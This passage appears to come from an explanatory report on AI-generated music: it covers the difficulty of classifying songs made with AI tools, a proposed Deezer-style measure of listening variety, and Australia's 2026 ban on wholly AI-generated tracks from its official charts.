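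The label "AI song" is also becoming hard to apply. Stereogum reports that many studio tools now contain AI, and that the pop singer Charli XCX used one on a recent album track. A researcher comparing AI songs with human songs would have to decide how to classify "The Adult I Dreamed Of", which has human-written words and an artificial voice. Measuring the sound of all the songs would avoid the problem, since a chart can grow more uniform regardless of who or what made the music.

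A streaming service could measure AI's effect on the variety of what people hear by taking every song its users played in a month, counting only genuine plays, and calculating the effective number of styles with and without the AI songs. Nobody has yet done this, though Deezer already has the play counts and the labels identifying AI songs. Repeating the measurement each year would show whether a fall in variety came from AI songs or from changes in human music, but it would miss human musicians who had started to imitate AI.

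Official charts may become less useful for measuring how much people listen to AI music, because a chart that excludes AI songs can't show how often they are played. In August 2026 Australia's record industry announced that it would bar wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts, as ROCK 102's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* reports. Stereogum's *Australia Bans AI-Generated Songs From Music Charts* (2026) adds that the rule takes account of global principles from the IFPI, the international record-industry body, so other countries may adopt similar rules. Deezer's survey suggests the public would approve, since 60% of streaming users wanted such tracks kept off the major charts.
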